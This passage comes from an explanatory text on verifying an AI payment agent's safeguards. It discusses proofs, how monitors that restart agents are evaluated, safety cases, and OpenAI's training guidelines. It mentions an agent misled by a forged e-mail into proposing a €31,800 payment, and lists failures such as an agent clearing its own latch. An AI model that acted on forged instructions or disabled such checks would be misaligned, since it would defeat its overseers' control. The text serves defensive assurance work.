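A proof can cover every input, including those an adversary would choose. Testing can sometimes do the same for a single rule. For example, a program could try all ten million amounts from one cent to €100,000. Once the verdict also depends on the supplier and earlier payments, there are too many combinations to try, but a proof can still cover them.

The proof, however, applies to a mathematical model of the gate and establishes only what the specification states. Suppose the company intends a limit of €50,000 and proves that the gate never releases an order with an amount above 50,000. If the specification does not mention the currency, an order for £50,000 satisfies it, although that is more than €50,000.

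The running program may also differ from the model. The model might treat amounts as whole numbers of any size while the program stores them in a fixed number of bits. A number too large for its storage, like the one on Ariane 5, would then make the program fail even though the proof still holds. Testers can look for such differences by comparing the program with the model, as SoundGate's developer did. Fault injection checks other assumptions, such as that the disk keeps every write it has confirmed. The company could therefore prove that the small set of rules for deciding on a payment is correct, and test whether the program matches the model and whether everything around it works.

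### Judging a monitor by its decisions

Some monitors predict that an agent is going to fail and restart it from the beginning. Developers usually report how accurate such predictions are. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, argue that the value of a monitor depends on what the restart achieves. Let *q* be the probability that an agent succeeds if it continues, and *p* the probability that a fresh attempt succeeds with the remaining budget. The monitor catches a share τ of the failing attempts and wrongly interrupts a share φ of the successful ones. The restarts then change the success rate by

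(1 − *q*)τ*p* − *q*φ(1 − *p*)

The first term is the share of attempts that would have failed but succeed after a restart, and the second is the share that would have succeeded but fail after one. If half of all attempts would succeed and the monitor judges 90 per cent of each group correctly, the expression becomes 0.5*p* − 0.05. At that accuracy, the monitor lowers the success rate by five percentage points if fresh attempts never succeed (*p* = 0) and raises it by 35 points if they succeed 80 per cent of the time (*p* = 0.8).

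Jain and Vedam calculated this result rather than measuring it. They ran a coding agent 194 times on 19 problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, all involving SymPy, a mathematics library. In most runs, a separate program tested the code after each of the agent's actions, so they knew when the agent had first solved the problem. They then used the first 70 runs to calculate what would have happened if the agent had started again after 16 model calls, with a limit of 30 calls in total.

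| Model, on seven problems | One attempt of 30 calls | Restart after 16 calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.9% | 85.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68.6% | 26.3% |

DeepSeek often needed more than 16 calls, so the restart discarded work that was about to succeed. Luna's gain came entirely from one failed attempt at one problem, and it did not recur on 12 new problems. On seven of them, every attempt succeeded before the restart was due. On the five harder problems, only one of 25 attempts succeeded, at call 23, and a restart would have cut it off.

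Jain and Vedam also asked whether the data could show, for a given problem and moment, if restarting was better than continuing. In 103 comparisons at least one attempt was still running, and in none of them did the data show which option was better. This is unsurprising, because there were only five attempts per problem and model and the statistical method was deliberately cautious. The preprint covers a single software project and does not test a trained monitor, so it gives no reason to think that all such monitors are useless. Its argument against relying on accuracy is based mainly on the formula.

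Another experiment shows that indirect measures, such as how often an error occurs, can be misleading. At first, 18 of 20 attempts ended because the agent repeatedly produced invalid tool calls. Giving the agent a fresh conversation while keeping its edits eliminated this error, but the number of solved problems fell from one in 20 to none, and the average cost rose by 57 per cent.

A restarted payment agent would find the same forged e-mail, so Jain and Vedam's formula would probably show little or no gain. But the formula counts only completed tasks, and stopping the agent still saves €31,800. For each test, the company should record what the stop prevented and whether the valid work was completed afterwards, and judge its gate by both.

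### From test results to a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case links each claim to evidence and states what the claim assumes. For example, the company could claim that missed violations will cost it at most €250 a day on average. The evidence would be 3,000 clean tests, which limit the miss rate to 0.1 per cent, the rate of five invalid proposals a day, and the €50,000 limit (5 × 0.001 × €50,000 = €250). The claim assumes that real fraud resembles the test cases and that no payment bypasses the gate. The company would need to check the first assumption with adversarial testing and the second against the bank statement.

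Safety cases are common in industries like aviation and nuclear power but new in AI. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors.

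Several of OpenAI's guidelines resemble parts of the payment design. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists storing agents' transcripts in write-once storage and repeatedly attacking the isolated environment with versions of the model from the training run. Several senior managers would review the safety case, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically, so the process would fail closed. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model.

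In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wanted an attempted violation to count as an incident even if a safeguard prevents it. By that standard, the blocked payment of €31,800 is still evidence against the agent, even though the gate worked.

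By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage. It also signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert safeguards. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Thezvi thinks the arrangement still falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

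People who have to build an argument for safety may start to look only for evidence that supports it. The company can reduce this danger by deciding before the tests which results will block deployment:

- An order reached the simulated bank without an earlier "allow" verdict for the same amount and account.
- A deterministic rule released a seeded violation.
- The gate released a payment while it could not complete its check or write to its log.
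- An order left the gate after the latch had taken effect.
- An agent cleared the latch, or a reset released waiting proposals without a new check.
- The outside checker missed a change to a record that a checkpoint covered, or a payment without a record.
- False refusals or the time to restart exceeded the limits the company had set.
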